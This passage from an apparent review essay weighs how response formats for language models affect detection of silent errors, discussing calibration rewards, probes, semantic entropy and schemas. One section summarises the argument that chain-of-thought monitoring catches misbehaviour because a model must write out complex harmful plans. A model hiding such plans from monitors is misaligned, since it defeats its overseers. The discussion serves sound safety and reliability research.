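Another version of the model was trained to state its confidence after answering. If p is the stated confidence, the reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. For a model that is right with probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the model states its true probability of being right (p = q). The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. However, the model became too cautious on some questions. On trivia, it was right 68% of the time,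 but its average confidence in its right answers was 0.55.

### Monitorability as a design criterion

The best-known argument for considering monitorability in AI design is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. It recommends that developers weigh monitorability alongside capability and safety when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. The paper also accepts that a developer may give up a little monitorability for a large gain in alignment.

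Their argument concerns misbehavior and does not cover most ordinary errors. It relies partly on the claim that a model has to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult, so a complicated harmful plan would leave traces. A model can recall a false date without writing out any reasoning. It does have to write out a long calculation, so the argument extends more naturally to mistakes made there.

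*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) calls monitorability "a design problem, not only a diagnostic one", but it is about architecture and training, not response formats. Ahmed and colleagues say that a deployment should minimize silent errors, and Usman wants the people who review prompts to review schemas as well. These are the closest arguments about ordinary errors, but neither recommends choosing a format because a particular detector works better with it.

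### Should formats serve detection?

Error detectability is worth considering alongside accuracy when choosing a response format, because silent errors are the ones that reach users, and comparing formats only by accuracy can hide them. Changing the format also takes little work compared with training a better model, especially before launch. Once a product is running, the change takes more work because the team has to update the software that reads the answers, reset the alarm threshold and perhaps retrain a probe.

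Critics can reply that it is better to fit the detector to the format. Jang and colleagues provide good evidence for this, since refitting their probe restored its performance after the meaning of the reply changed. On a safety task with a negated question, refitting raised the probe's AUROC from 0.480 to 0.881. A team that can refit its detector this easily has little reason to change the response format its users see.

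But refitting can't recover information that the format has removed, such as disagreement hidden by a short list of options or parse failures prevented by constrained decoding. A probe might still detect the errors, but many developers can't access the model's hidden states.

A second objection is that better models may make the gain too small to matter. Three of the newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format, and Ahmed and colleagues say their own effect may shrink with scale. Still, GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction when answering in prose but always did when a schema required one. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer mistakes when Li and colleagues spelled out the required response, and many more of its answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. In both cases, a clearer or more permissive schema fixed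 most of the problem, so these results support improving JSON schemas rather than abandoning JSON. So far, there is little evidence that switching frontier models from JSON to prose would make their remaining errors easier to detect.

A harder objection to answer is that a format tuned to one detector may fail with the next. The switch between token entropy and semantic entropy is one example. Pandey and colleagues give another. They found that counting hedges in the reasoning added nothing beyond response length on Apple's model, although hedges had worked better than length on larger reasoning models. A team that chose a wordy format to suit a hedge counter could lose the benefit when it changed models.

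It is best to choose a format for features that don't depend on a particular detector. An "unknown" option, separate fields for separate claims, and outputs that fail visibly are useful whether the answers are checked by a probe, a human reviewer or a few lines of code. A difference of 0.03 in one detector's AUROC is a much weaker reason to choose a format, since the next model update could easily erase it.
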